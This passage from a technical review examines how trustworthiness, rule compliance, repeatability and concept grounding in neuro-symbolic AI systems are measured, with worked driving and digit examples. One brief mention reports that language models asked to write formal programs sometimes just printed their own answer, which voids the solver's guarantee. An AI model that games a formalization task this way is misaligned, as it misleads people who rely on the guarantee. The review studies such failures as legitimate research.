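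Agiollo and Omicini suggest measuring accountability by changing the inputs slightly and checking how much the explanations change. This would catch a system that gives one reason for refusing a loan and a completely different one after a trivial change to the application. But an explanation can be stable and wrong. If the car's extractor always reports pedestrians as red lights, the car's explanations might hardly vary.

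They also find a validity problem in the existing research. Several papers call a hybrid system robust because it performs well on complex inputs or on inputs unlike its training data. Agiollo and Omicini call this flexibility and reserve "robustness" for stability, meaning that small changes to an input don't disrupt the output. A system can be flexible without being stable. For example, a self-driving car might cope with a city it has never seen but miss a red light because of a sticker on the lens. Robustness scores from different papers may therefore measure different qualities.

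### Combining the scores

Agiollo and Omicini doubt that a single general metric of trustworthiness is feasible. They recommend a large set of narrow metrics instead, each producing one number, such as a score for bias against a particular group. People can then combine these numbers into an overall score, weighted by what matters most in their situation.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on robustness and 0.5 on transparency, while system B scores 0.6 and 0.8:

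| System | Robustness weighted 0.7, transparency 0.3 | Robustness weighted 0.3, transparency 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 |
| B | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66 | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.74 |

With equal weights, both systems score exactly 0.70. The systems are the same in both columns, so an overall score means little to a reader who doesn't know the weights.

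Agiollo and Omicini would presumably reply that the weights should depend on the use. Robustness matters most for a car that has to brake in fog, and transparency for a lender that has to justify refusals. Two buyers can then rank A and B differently and both be right. This is a good reply if someone with no stake in the result sets the weights before seeing the scores. If the vendors set them afterwards, the makers of A and B can each choose weights that rank their own system as more trustworthy.

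Even well-chosen weights let a high score on one quality make up for a very low score on another. A third system with perfect robustness and no transparency would score 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 with the first set of weights, which is higher than B's score. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants the brakes to work. But the argument for auditability needs all five of its premises, so a perfect log doesn't make up for symbols that stand for the wrong things. A minimum score for each quality would suit an audit better than a weighted sum.

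### Sixteen desiderata

Another approach is to list the abilities that a trustworthy system should have and check them off. In 2023 Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus published 16 such desiderata. Lenat had founded Cyc, a project that has spent four decades writing down common-sense knowledge as logical statements, and the two argued that language models would need to be paired with a system like it. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, summarise the list, which falls roughly into four groups:

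- **Reasoning:** deduction, induction, analogy, abduction, coping with missing information, and understanding statements about beliefs, hopes and obligations.
- **Justifying and revising conclusions:** explaining answers, giving arguments for and against, and changing a conclusion when new information arrives.
- **Awareness of the situation:** a model of the person in the conversation, sensitivity to context, and knowledge of how reliable its own knowledge is.
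- **Practical requirements:** explicit ethical principles, sufficient speed, sufficient command of language, and broad and deep knowledge.

Tudor and colleagues add two desiderata, detecting inconsistencies and reasoning about several possible worlds, and then rate s(CASP), Cyc and deep learning on all 18. s(CASP) is a reasoning program that starts from a question, works backwards through its rules, and can print the resulting proof in ordinary language. By their ratings, it fully achieves 17 of the desiderata and partly achieves the other, analogy. Cyc fully achieves seven and deep learning four.

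These ratings rest on argument, and the three approaches were not run on a common set of tests. Some of the paper's authors helped develop s(CASP). That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but several are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. s(CASP) gets full marks for broad and deep knowledge and Cyc gets none, yet the conclusion says that s(CASP) still needs a large foundation of common-sense knowledge "like Cyc already possesses". s(CASP) also gets full marks for speed, although the paper says the system needs to be more efficient before it can be considered truly reliable.

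s(CASP) earns full marks for language and for modelling the other person because developers can connect it to a language model, so those marks belong to the combination of systems. This is a legitimate way to build a hybrid system, but the language model brings its own weaknesses. In the paper's restaurant chatbot, a language model turns the customer's words into logical statements and s(CASP) reasons from them. Its proof can explain why a restaurant fits a request for cheap Italian food, but if the language model misread the customer's budget, the proof starts from a false statement.

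Similarly, s(CASP) counts as explicitly ethical because users can easily add ethical constraints, so a version without any would get the same mark. On knowledge of its own reliability, the authors point out that s(CASP) records what it has established and whether it did so by assumption or by well-founded reasoning. An auditor would find that record useful, but couldn't use it to tell whether a camera system misclassified a person as a lamp post.

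The list is still a reasonable guide to what people might want from a general reasoner, and s(CASP) has had some success outside research. A Finnish company used it in a clozapine treatment guide that is certified under the EU's rules for medical devices. But the ratings mainly show that someone can argue for s(CASP) under each heading.

### How often anyone measures these qualities

Colelough and Regli (2025) reviewed research on hybrid systems from 2020 to 2024, and other papers often cite their counts. Rombach and colleagues, for example, report that explainability featured in 28% of 167 publications, and learning and inference in 63%. But Colelough and Regli dropped nine of the 167 before counting, so their 28% is 44 of 158 papers.

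More importantly, the figure counts papers about explainability and trustworthiness, whether or not they measured either. A paper that proposes a more explainable design without testing the explanations would still count. The review also consists almost entirely of papers with public code, so it may not represent the whole field. At most, the 28% shows that a minority of this research is about explainability.

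A smaller review, *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel–Delétie and Sarker, 2024), is more relevant to measurement. Michel–Delétie and Sarker searched more than 10,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2021 and 2022 for hybrid methods with trustworthiness as a central aim. They found 54, of which 52 were about interpretability, one was about fairness and one was about safety. They excluded papers mainly about robustness because these were hard to tell apart from papers about performance, so the review doesn't show how common robustness work is.

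All 54 papers treat trustworthiness as a central aim, but according to Michel–Delétie and Sarker, they seldom assess whether explanations match the actual decision-making, and a reader usually has to study the method in depth to find out. Michel–Delétie and Sarker also found no standard metrics for comparing methods, and they cite user studies in only five papers.

They also sorted 34 of the papers by how the explanation arises. In 24 it came from the system's design, and in eight a separate method produced it afterwards. Michel–Delétie and Sarker question whether explanations produced afterwards contribute to trustworthiness at all, since they can conceal a flaw in the real decision process.

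The situation doesn't seem to have improved much since 2022. In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep neural networks. They found that researchers evaluate their methods in many different ways, that few studies include human participants, and that only a minority of papers explicitly connect their work to policy or risk controls.

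Stan and colleagues recommend that researchers report faithfulness and compliance with constraints alongside accuracy. For high-stakes uses, they also call for user studies or for test procedures designed around auditors. In such a test, researchers could give auditors the records of a system that has made some wrong decisions and count how many of those decisions the auditors find. This would measure auditability more directly than any score in CREST or the EU-based list.

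## Consistency with the rules, across repeats and across equivalent wordings

In CREST, consistency means giving the same answer however users phrase a question. Other researchers use the word to mean that a system's outputs obey the rules, or that the system behaves the same when someone rewords the rules without changing their meaning. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

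### Three properties with one name

| Property | Meaning | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Outputs never contradict the rules, given the predicted concepts | Share of outputs that break no rule |
| Stability | A case gets the same output when someone repeats or rewords it | Share of cases with the same output every time |
| Independence from notation | Logically equivalent rules lead to the same behaviour | Share of test cases on which systems built from the two versions agree |

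Suppose a self-driving car must stop at red lights, and a language model describes its dashcam images to a solver. The model reports a red light in a dim image on one run and no red light on the next, so the solver derives "stop" and then "go". Both outputs comply with the rule, but the system is unstable. Another car might output "red light: yes, go" every time it sees the same image, which is stable but breaks the rule. A third car might follow the rule and give the same output on every run, but stop for different images if it were retrained with an equivalent rule written differently.

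Compliance scores also depend on how many rules there are. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, added 243 logical requirements to a dataset of driving videos, for example that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. According to *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023), at least 89% of the predictions that ordinary networks made on this dataset broke at least one requirement, whatever confidence threshold the researchers chose. A network that broke each of 243 rules independently in only 1% of its predictions would break at least one rule in 91% of them. A compliance score is much easier to interpret if it comes with the violation rate for each rule.

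### Which designs guarantee compliance

DeepProbLog guarantees compliance because its inference layer computes a label's probability by adding up only the combinations of concepts that entail that label. A combination that includes a red light, for example, adds nothing to the probability of "go". Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, offer the same guarantee for a network that outputs several connected values at once. Their layer sets the probability of every forbidden combination of values to zero and scales up the rest to sum to 1.

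Suppose a single network outputs both the concepts and the label for the car. It gives 0.9 to "red light", 0.2 to "pedestrian" and only 0.3 to "stop". If the three are independent, the layer changes the probabilities as follows:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Label | Network alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | go | 0.504 | 0 |
| yes | no | stop | 0.216 | 0.65 |
| no | no | go | 0.056 | 0.17 |
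| yes | yes | stop | 0.054 | 0.16 |
| no | yes | stop | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Three other forbidden combinations | | | 0.164 | 0 |

The network's most probable output is "red light, no pedestrian, go", which the rule forbids. The permitted combinations have a total probability of 0.332, so the layer divides each one's probability by 0.332. The most probable output is now "red light, no pedestrian, stop". The layer does this for every image, including images unlike anything in the training data.

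The semantic loss only encourages compliance. For an image x with the correct label y, the penalty is:

SL(x, y) = −ln Σ P(c | x), where the sum runs over every c that satisfies K together with y

For the car, whose correct label is "stop", the sum is again 0.92, so the penalty is −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.083. It is small even though the network gives "stop" a probability of only 0.3, because this version of the penalty depends only on the concepts. The ordinary training loss covers the label and is much larger, at −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20. Together, the two losses push the concepts and the label towards the correct answer on the training images, and therefore towards agreement with each other.

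On a new image there is no correct label and no penalty, so nothing corrects the network's output, and in this case the car drives through the red light. Marconato and colleagues point out that even a semantic loss of exactly zero in training might not stay zero on new images.

Xu and colleagues measured how much the semantic loss penalty helps. In one experiment, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some of the connections missing. The penalty raised the share of test outputs that were valid paths between the two points from 7.0% to 69.9%. In another, a network predicted how people would rank four kinds of sushi, and the share of valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. Even with the penalty, about three in ten paths and almost half the rankings broke the rules. Ahmed and colleagues also tested their layer on pathfinding and preferences, and all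 of its outputs followed the rules, as the design ensures.

The remaining designs vary:

- **Abductive learning** guarantees compliance, according to Marconato and colleagues, because the rules derive the label from the predicted concepts.
- **Logic Tensor Networks** use the rules when they choose a label, but they first settle on the most probable concepts. If the extractor gives 0.6 to "red" and 0.7 to "green" for a single traffic light, the most probable combination is both, which is impossible, and no choice of label can repair that. Marconato and colleagues mention CCN+, a layer based on fuzzy logic, as a way to enforce compliance.
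- **A language model with a solver** gets conclusions that follow from its formulas, provided that the solver actually does the solving. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) found that models asked only to write a formal program often worked out the answer themselves first. Usually this was just wasted effort, but occasionally the program simply printed the model's own answer, and the solver's guarantee no longer applied.

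### When equivalent rules behave differently

Xu and colleagues proved that logically equivalent rules have the same semantic loss. Like DeepProbLog's calculation, the loss depends only on which combinations satisfy the rule.

Fuzzy logic calculates with the formula as written, so it doesn't guarantee that equivalent wordings get the same value. The operators that give "pedestrian or pedestrian" a higher value than "pedestrian" also give "pedestrian and pedestrian" a lower one. If "pedestrian" is 0.5, "pedestrian and pedestrian" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

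Nobody is likely to write "A and A" in a traffic rule, but less obvious repetition has the same effect. Here are two ways to write "if there is a red light, stop", with both "red light" and "stop" at 0.5:

| Wording of the rule | Fuzzy value | Slope with respect to "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| No red light, or stop | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| No red light, or a red light and stop | 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.625 | 0.25 |

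An auditor who compared the two rule files would correctly find that they mean the same thing, but the longer wording pushes the network towards "stop" only half as hard during training.

Xu and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tried a fuzzy penalty instead of the semantic loss. They wrote in two reasonable ways the rule that exactly one of the ten digit outputs must be true. One version equaled 1 whatever the network's output, so the network could learn nothing from it. The other stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning did not make it useful.

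Some versions of fuzzy logic avoid the problem with "A and A". If "and" takes the smaller of two values, "A and A" stays at 0.5. But then only the smaller value affects the result, so training can improve just one part of a long rule at a time. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) compared many fuzzy operators and found that the combinations that learned best no longer satisfied the usual laws of logic. Designers who choose fuzzy logic for its speed may therefore have to accept some differences in results between equivalent wordings. They can check for these differences before training, with little computation, by calculating the values and slopes of several equivalent wordings for a range of inputs.

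### Repeating and rewording a case

A trained image network normally gives the same output for the same image, so repeatability is mainly a concern for systems that include a language model. Language models choose their words partly at random, and developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the same prompt should in theory produce the same output every time, but *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) notes that in practice this varies between platforms.

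Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, tested a hybrid system that decides whether an insurance policy covers a claim. A language model translates the policy document, which is 20 to 50 pages long, into logical rules once. For each claim, a smaller model then extracts the facts, such as who is related to whom, and a solver derives the decision. Peer and Stabinger ran the system repeatedly at a temperature of zero on 600 claims from three kinds of insurance. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent and its standard deviation across runs:

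| System | Travel | Electronics | Dental |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 72.94 ± 0.0 | 74.00 ± 0.0 | 88.64 ± 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 65.88 ± 1.18 | 73.13 ± 1.9 | 91.5 ± 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 50.98 ± 0.55 | 60.67 ± 0.0 | 76.09 ± 0.0 |

ATA's accuracy didn't vary at all, but with reasoning turned off, the plain language model's accuracy didn't vary on two of the three datasets either. ATA also uses Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning to process claims. Much of ATA's stability may therefore come from turning off the model's reasoning, and the logic may mainly help keep accuracy high when reasoning is off.

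Peer and Stabinger also had a language model write three paraphrases of every travel claim. The standard deviation rose from 0.0 to 0.15 percentage points for ATA and from 1.18 to 1.47 for the model with reasoning. When they swapped in three other language models, accuracy varied by 1.07 points for ATA and by 4.89 for the language models on their own.

These figures describe total accuracy, which can hide changes in individual decisions. If a system wrongly refuses Anna's claim on Monday and Ben's on Tuesday, its accuracy is the same on both days. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) has the same limitation. A language model combined with solvers completed between 518 and 527 tasks in each of three runs at a high temperature, but these totals don't show how many tasks were completed in every run. Peer and Stabinger work for a company, Otera, and their datasets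 are not public, so outsiders can't check the individual decisions.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, did compare individual answers. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English, to translate into the proof language Lean and then prove. In one version the model did everything in a single pass, and in the other it translated the problem first and wrote the proof in a separate step. They ran each version three times at a temperature of 1.0 and counted the problems that got the same answer all three times:

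| Problem set | Model | Single pass | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (203 problems) | GPT-5 | 93.6% | 71.9% |
| FOLIO (203 problems) | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 68.3% |
| Multi-LogiEval (100 problems) | GPT-5 | 82.0% | 61.0% |
| Multi-LogiEval (100 problems) | DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 64.6% |

Separating translation from proof made the answers much less stable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to translations that changed between runs. For example, a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. Both versions used Lean, so the experiment doesn't compare hybrid systems with language models alone.

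The results are compatible with those for ATA. Kim and colleagues used a higher temperature, and their models retranslated every premise on each run, whereas ATA translates the policy once and reuses the rules. Fixing the rules in advance removes a major source of variation and gives an auditor a single version to check.

A more recent system, *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), also fixes its rules in advance. It turns a written policy into a program that asks small language models narrow questions and combines the answers with ordinary code. Mazza and Levi report that reasoning models change a substantial share of their verdicts across repeated runs, while SCOPE's stay nearly fixed. As with ATA, the small models run without reasoning and the authors work for a company, Plurai.

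Rewording a problem can cause more trouble than repeating it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, edited logic problems by hand without changing their meaning, had GPT-4 translate them, and passed the results to solvers. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on average when they replaced names with pronouns or descriptions, by 22 when they used synonyms, and by 11 to 13 when they changed the grammar.

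The main cause was that the model used two symbols for one concept. If a problem states that every student gets a discount and that Anna is a pupil, a person will conclude that Anna gets a discount, but a solver can't reach that conclusion if it receives "student" and "pupil" as separate symbols. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model keep a table of expressions that share a symbol.

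GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may lose much less. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), the share of mathematical statements and proofs that Gemini 3.1 Pro translated fully correctly fell from 26.4% to between 23.6% and 24.6% after paraphrasing. On another dataset, a small specialised model improved from 1.2% to 12.7% with one style of paraphrase. So a test that uses only one wording can make a system look better or worse than it is.

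Some answers change even when the wording stays the same, so a good test of rewording also needs exact repeats. If 6% of answers change when researchers repeat the questions and 8% change when they paraphrase them, the rewording probably accounts for only about two of the eight percentage points.

### What a guarantee of compliance is worth

Compliance is relative to the predicted concepts, so a car whose extractor misses a child on a crossing complies perfectly if it drives on.

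A system's outputs can comply with a rule and still be incorrect. In the grid experiment with the semantic loss, 69.9% of the network's outputs were valid paths, but only 28.5% matched the shortest path in the test data. About 41% therefore followed the rule but were not the expected answer. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result when a language model wrote a rule that allowed only 2% of the outputs it should have. All the system's outputs still complied with the correct rule, but its F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.70 because most valid outputs had become impossible.

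When the design guarantees compliance, a test score of 100% only checks for software bugs. An untrained network with random weights would get the same score if it had the same layer on top. A vendor who lists "100% rule compliance" among the test results is presenting a fact about the architecture as evidence about the trained system. For a network trained with the semantic loss, the score is informative because it could have been lower.

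Supporters of guaranteed compliance can reply that the guarantee is valuable because it doesn't depend on a test. It covers fog, unfamiliar cities and every other situation the testers didn't think of, and it rules out failures in which the system recognises a red light and drives on anyway. The violations in ROAD-R suggest that ordinary networks produce contradictory outputs often enough for this to matter. The guarantee also helps investigators, because if a car with such a layer runs a red light and its log is accurate, they can look for the fault in the concepts or the rules.

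This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but the guarantee can hide a warning sign from auditors. In the example with the layer, the network alone gave a probability of only 0.332 to outputs that obey the rule, so its concepts and its label strongly conflicted. Without the layer, the log would have shown "red light: yes" next to "go", and an auditor would have known something was wrong. With the layer, the log shows an unremarkable stop. Designers can keep the warning by also recording the 0.332, which the layer has to calculate anyway.

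## Grounding, or whether the symbols mean what their names say

A guarantee that a system follows its rules covers only the step from the concepts to the decision. It does not cover grounding, the link between a symbol such as "pedestrian" and the pedestrians in the street, which determines whether the concepts are right. Grounding can fail without lowering a system's accuracy. A system trained only on final labels can learn a reasoning shortcut, a way of reaching correct, rule-compliant decisions through wrongly grounded concepts.

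### How a shortcut arises

Marconato and colleagues start with a tiny version of digit addition. The training set has two examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A network classifies each image separately, and the rule adds up the results. The developers want the network to recognise the digits, but another reading also produces both labels:

| Image | Intended reading | Shortcut |
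|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

With the shortcut, the sums are 5 + 4 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Both labels are right, so training has nothing left to correct, but two images of a 2 would get the label 8 instead of 4. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the data, and only one is correct.

The car's extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights has learned a shortcut too. An extractor could also satisfy the driving rule by reporting a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never reporting a pedestrian. Even a training set with every possible combination of lights and pedestrians would not reveal either mistake, because both extractors lead to the correct decision on every image.

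The swap becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, imagine that developers reuse the car's extractor in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. Suppose the extractor swaps the two concepts and the ambulance is on its way to a patient:

1. A pedestrian steps onto the road. There is no red light.
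2. The extractor reports "red light: yes, pedestrian: no".
3. The rules allow the ambulance to pass a red light in an emergency, so the inference layer derives "go".
4. The ambulance drives at the pedestrian, and the trace records a lawful decision.

### Why more data doesn't solve the problem

For an image with the label "stop", the training loss depends on the total probability of the three combinations that lead to "stop". Moving probability from one of these to another changes neither the total nor the loss. The same is true for every further image. Marconato and colleagues prove more generally that if several concept combinations lead to the same label, even unlimited data with perfect labels can't single out the correct extractor.

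The 2023 paper also gives a formula for the number of shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) the combination that the extractor reports for it, and β the function that derives a label from a combination. Then:

number of shortcuts = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over every mapping α that the extractor can learn. The term in brackets is 1 if the mapping gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. The final −1 removes the correct mapping from the count.

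One of Marconato and colleagues' examples is XOR, which labels two bits 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Since 00 and 11 are both labeled 0, the extractor can report either combination for each of them and still get the label right, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The same is true of 01 and 10, so 4 × 4 = 16 mappings get every label right, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

Now suppose the same network has to read each bit separately. It can keep the bits as they are, flip them, always report 0, or always report 1. The last two would make every pair look equal and get the label for 01 wrong. Flipping turns 01 into 10, whose bits still differ, so it is the only shortcut left.

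For the car, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go", so an unrestricted extractor has 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 − 1 = 26 shortcuts. In general, M combinations that share a label multiply the number of mappings by M to the power of M, so ten such combinations multiply it by ten billion.

The count depends on the rules, the data and the mappings that the extractor can learn. It is the same for DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning, because they all derive the same label once the concepts are certain. Extractors can also mix shortcuts, for instance by giving "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.5 each. A count of zero rules out such mixtures too, provided that the inference layer becomes less certain of its answer when the concepts are split between different labels. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet this condition.

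The theory assumes that the true concepts contain everything that determines the label, that each image has one definite combination of concepts, and that each combination leads to a single label. Real footage can violate these assumptions. In fog, nobody may be able to tell whether there is a pedestrian. If the driver in a training video stopped for a fallen tree, the extractor can only produce the label "stop" by detecting a pedestrian or a red light that isn't there. An incomplete rule can therefore distort the concepts as well as the decisions.

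### How wrong the concepts can get

Knowledge complexity measures how much the labels reveal about the concepts. It is the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out:

KC = Σ P(y) × (number of combinations c that are incompatible with y), where the sum runs over all labels y

Two yes-or-no concepts have four possible combinations. "Go" rules out three of them and "stop" rules out one. If the two labels are equally common, the knowledge complexity is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

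Marconato and colleagues restate a 2024 theorem that if this number is below the number of combinations minus one (here 3), some extractor gets every label right while its concept error has no upper bound. The concept error for an image is −ln of the probability the extractor gives to the true combination, so it is 6.9 if that probability is one in a thousand and 13.8 if it is one in a million. For a "stop" image, the extractor can shift all its probability to a wrong combination that also leads to "stop", and the error grows without limit as it does so.

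Changing the mix of images doesn't help. If a share p of the images has the label "go", the knowledge complexity is 1 + 2p, which reaches 3 only if every image has that label. More detailed labels would help, such as "stop for a pedestrian", "stop for a light" and "stop for both", but collecting them amounts to labelling the concepts.

The theorem shows that a very bad extractor exists, but it does not show that training will find it. It also assumes that the network can learn any mapping, and restricting the network gives better results. Wang and colleagues (2023), whose work Marconato and colleagues summarise, studied systems that apply one network separately to each of k inputs, such as the digits in a sum. Their condition is that repeating a concept k times must give a different label for each concept. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different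 sums, but XOR does not because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1.

If the condition holds, reducing the label error also reduces the concept error, which is at most on the order of the label error to the power of 1/k. The concept error can be larger than the label error because some misreadings don't change the label. Suppose the label is the smaller of two digits, a rule that also meets the condition, and both images show a 4. If the network reads 10% of 4s as 5s, the label is wrong only when it misreads both images, because otherwise the smaller digit is still 4. If the mistakes are independent, that happens in 1% of these pairs, so a concept error of 10% produces a label error of only 1%. With addition, misreading either or both images changes the sum, and the label error would be 19%. The argument requires pairs of identical digits in the data, and the tiny training set with 60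 possible readings has none.

The guarantee requires many more training examples as the number of inputs grows. The required number rises at least in proportion to (1/ε)^k, where ε is the acceptable concept error and k is the number of inputs. For an error of 1%, this factor is 10,000 with two inputs and 100 million with four. The guarantee also doesn't cover the car example, where pedestrians and traffic lights appear in a single image. Developers could use an object detector to cut the image into pieces, but the detector's mistakes would then enter the training data.

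### What experiments have found

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) measured both labels and concepts on three tasks. In the first, each pair of handwritten digits was labelled only with its sum. Training used pairs in which both digits were even or both were odd, and the test used pairs with one of each. In the second, the system had to judge whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku board of handwritten digits was valid. The third, Kand-Logic, used scenes of coloured shapes that either followed a logical pattern or didn't.

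They compared four methods. Soft grounding searches among the concept combinations that fit each label, guided only by the network's own predictions. A second version of it keeps several candidate combinations for each training example instead of one. Neither version can handle Kand-Logic, which has too many combinations. The other two methods also use a single labelled example of each concept, called a prototype. One combines prototypes with the semantic loss, and the other, their own Soft-PNet, combines them with a search. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over ten runs:

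| Task | Method | Concepts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | Soft grounding | 27.3 | 5.1 |
| Digit sums | Soft grounding, several candidates | 26.6 | 4.0 |
| Digit sums | Prototypes and semantic loss | 85.4 | 73.8 |
| Digit sums | Soft-PNet | 96.4 | 93.0 |
| Sudoku | Soft grounding | 31.8 | 75.8 |
| Sudoku | Soft grounding, several candidates | 27.1 | 74.5 |
| Sudoku | Prototypes and semantic loss | 98.8 | 91.2 |
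| Sudoku | Soft-PNet | 98.6 | 89.8 |
| Kand-Logic | Prototypes and semantic loss | 91.5 | 83.8 |
| Kand-Logic | Soft-PNet | 90.3 | 81.6 |

With soft grounding, the system judged three quarters of the Sudoku boards correctly but recognised fewer than a third of the digits. A valid board stays valid if all the 1s and 2s trade places, and there are 24 ways to rename four digits. A random renaming leaves one digit in four unchanged on average, so a system that can tell the digits apart but assigns their names at random should get about 25% right, which is not far from the actual 31.8%. Renaming would not explain the misjudged boards, though, so the system had other faults besides this shortcut.

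Label accuracy can fall when the test differs from the training data, as it did with the digit sums. Two digits have an even sum if both are even or both are odd, and an odd sum otherwise, so no correct answer in the test had appeared as a training label. Wrong readings of the digits that had cancelled out in training no longer did, and label accuracy was only 5.1%.

A single labelled image per concept made a large difference, but not in every run. With prototypes and the semantic loss, label accuracy on the digit sums had a standard deviation of almost 30 percentage points. Galván-López and colleagues attribute this spread to runs that ended in shortcuts. One good run is therefore weak evidence that a method grounds its concepts reliably.

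These images are simple and artificial. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced rsbench, the standard collection of harder tasks, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. It includes tasks on arithmetic, geometric shapes and driving, along with tools for measuring concept quality. The researchers concluded that learning good concepts is far from solved, for purely neural models as well as hybrid ones.

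The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues suggests that this still holds for real images. It reports that concept labels and prototypes have each prevented all shortcuts on the arithmetic and shape tasks. On BDD-OIA, the dataset of real dashcam images behind the driving example, researchers have tested four remedies, including these two, and none prevented all shortcuts.

A system that learns its rules as well as its concepts can have more shortcuts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods for such systems often failed to learn the right concepts and rules, even with several remedies combined. Suppose a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training data contain every type of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could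 report 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, and learn to subtract the second number from the first. That gives the right label for every training pair, but −1 for the missing type. The model identifies odd and even digits correctly, so concept labels alone would not reveal the mistake in the rule.

A large pretrained model could supply the concepts instead. Marconato and colleagues expect such models to have learned many elementary concepts, such as colours and shapes, because they need them to match millions of images to captions. They also cite 2025 studies in which these models misidentified basic visual concepts, so training on the models' labels can introduce errors. Current models may well do better, but an auditor would still need evidence that "pedestrian" means the same thing in the model as in the policy. In another 2025 study, Stein and colleagues found that language models that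 write both the concepts and the program for a task sometimes get correct answers from poorly grounded symbols.

### How to detect wrong concepts

The most direct test is to have people label the concepts in some images and compare their labels with the extractor's. This takes much less work than labelling a whole training set. If the car consistently swaps its concepts, one image of a pedestrian at a green light is enough to show it. Mistakes that occur only in rare combinations take more images to find.

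Accuracy can mislead for rare concepts. If pedestrians appear in 5% of the images, an extractor that never detects one is 95% accurate on "pedestrian". The F1 score, which would be 0 here, is more informative. In the Kand-Logic experiment, the system with prototypes and the semantic loss had a concept accuracy of 91.5% but an F1 score of 81.8%.

An average score over all concepts can also hide large differences between them. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which the label is the larger of two digits. If the digits are random, only one pair in 100 has the label 0, compared with 19 that have the label 9. The label 0 reveals both digits, but it is so rare that the network may learn to recognise 9s much better than 0s. Auditors should look at each concept's score separately, especially for concepts that matter for safety.

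Another metric, concept collapse, measures how far the extractor merges different combinations into one:

collapse = 1 − p/m

Collapse is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible combinations and p is the number that the extractor ever reports. The car that reports both red lights and pedestrians as red lights uses only two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The car that swaps the two concepts uses all four, so its collapse is 0, the same as for a perfect extractor. A high value indicates a problem, but a low one doesn't show that the concepts are right.

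Other methods need no labelled concepts because they analyse the task. The countrss tool, part of rsbench, estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network. Checking every mapping is impractical even for small tasks because the number of mappings grows so quickly. Two yes-or-no concepts allow 4⁴ = 256 mappings, and three allow 8⁸, or almost 17 million. The tool instead writes the conditions for a shortcut as a logical formula and uses an approximate solver to count the formula's solutions. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes that the extractor processes each object separately, so it can undercount shortcuts for a network that doesn't.

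Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check directly whether the rules fix the meaning of each network output. Their procedure first confirms that the intended meanings satisfy the rules and then searches for any other assignment that does. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind it searched for. They applied it to eight rsbench tasks, once allowing several outputs to share a meaning and once allowing only one-to-one assignments:

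| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts, sharing allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
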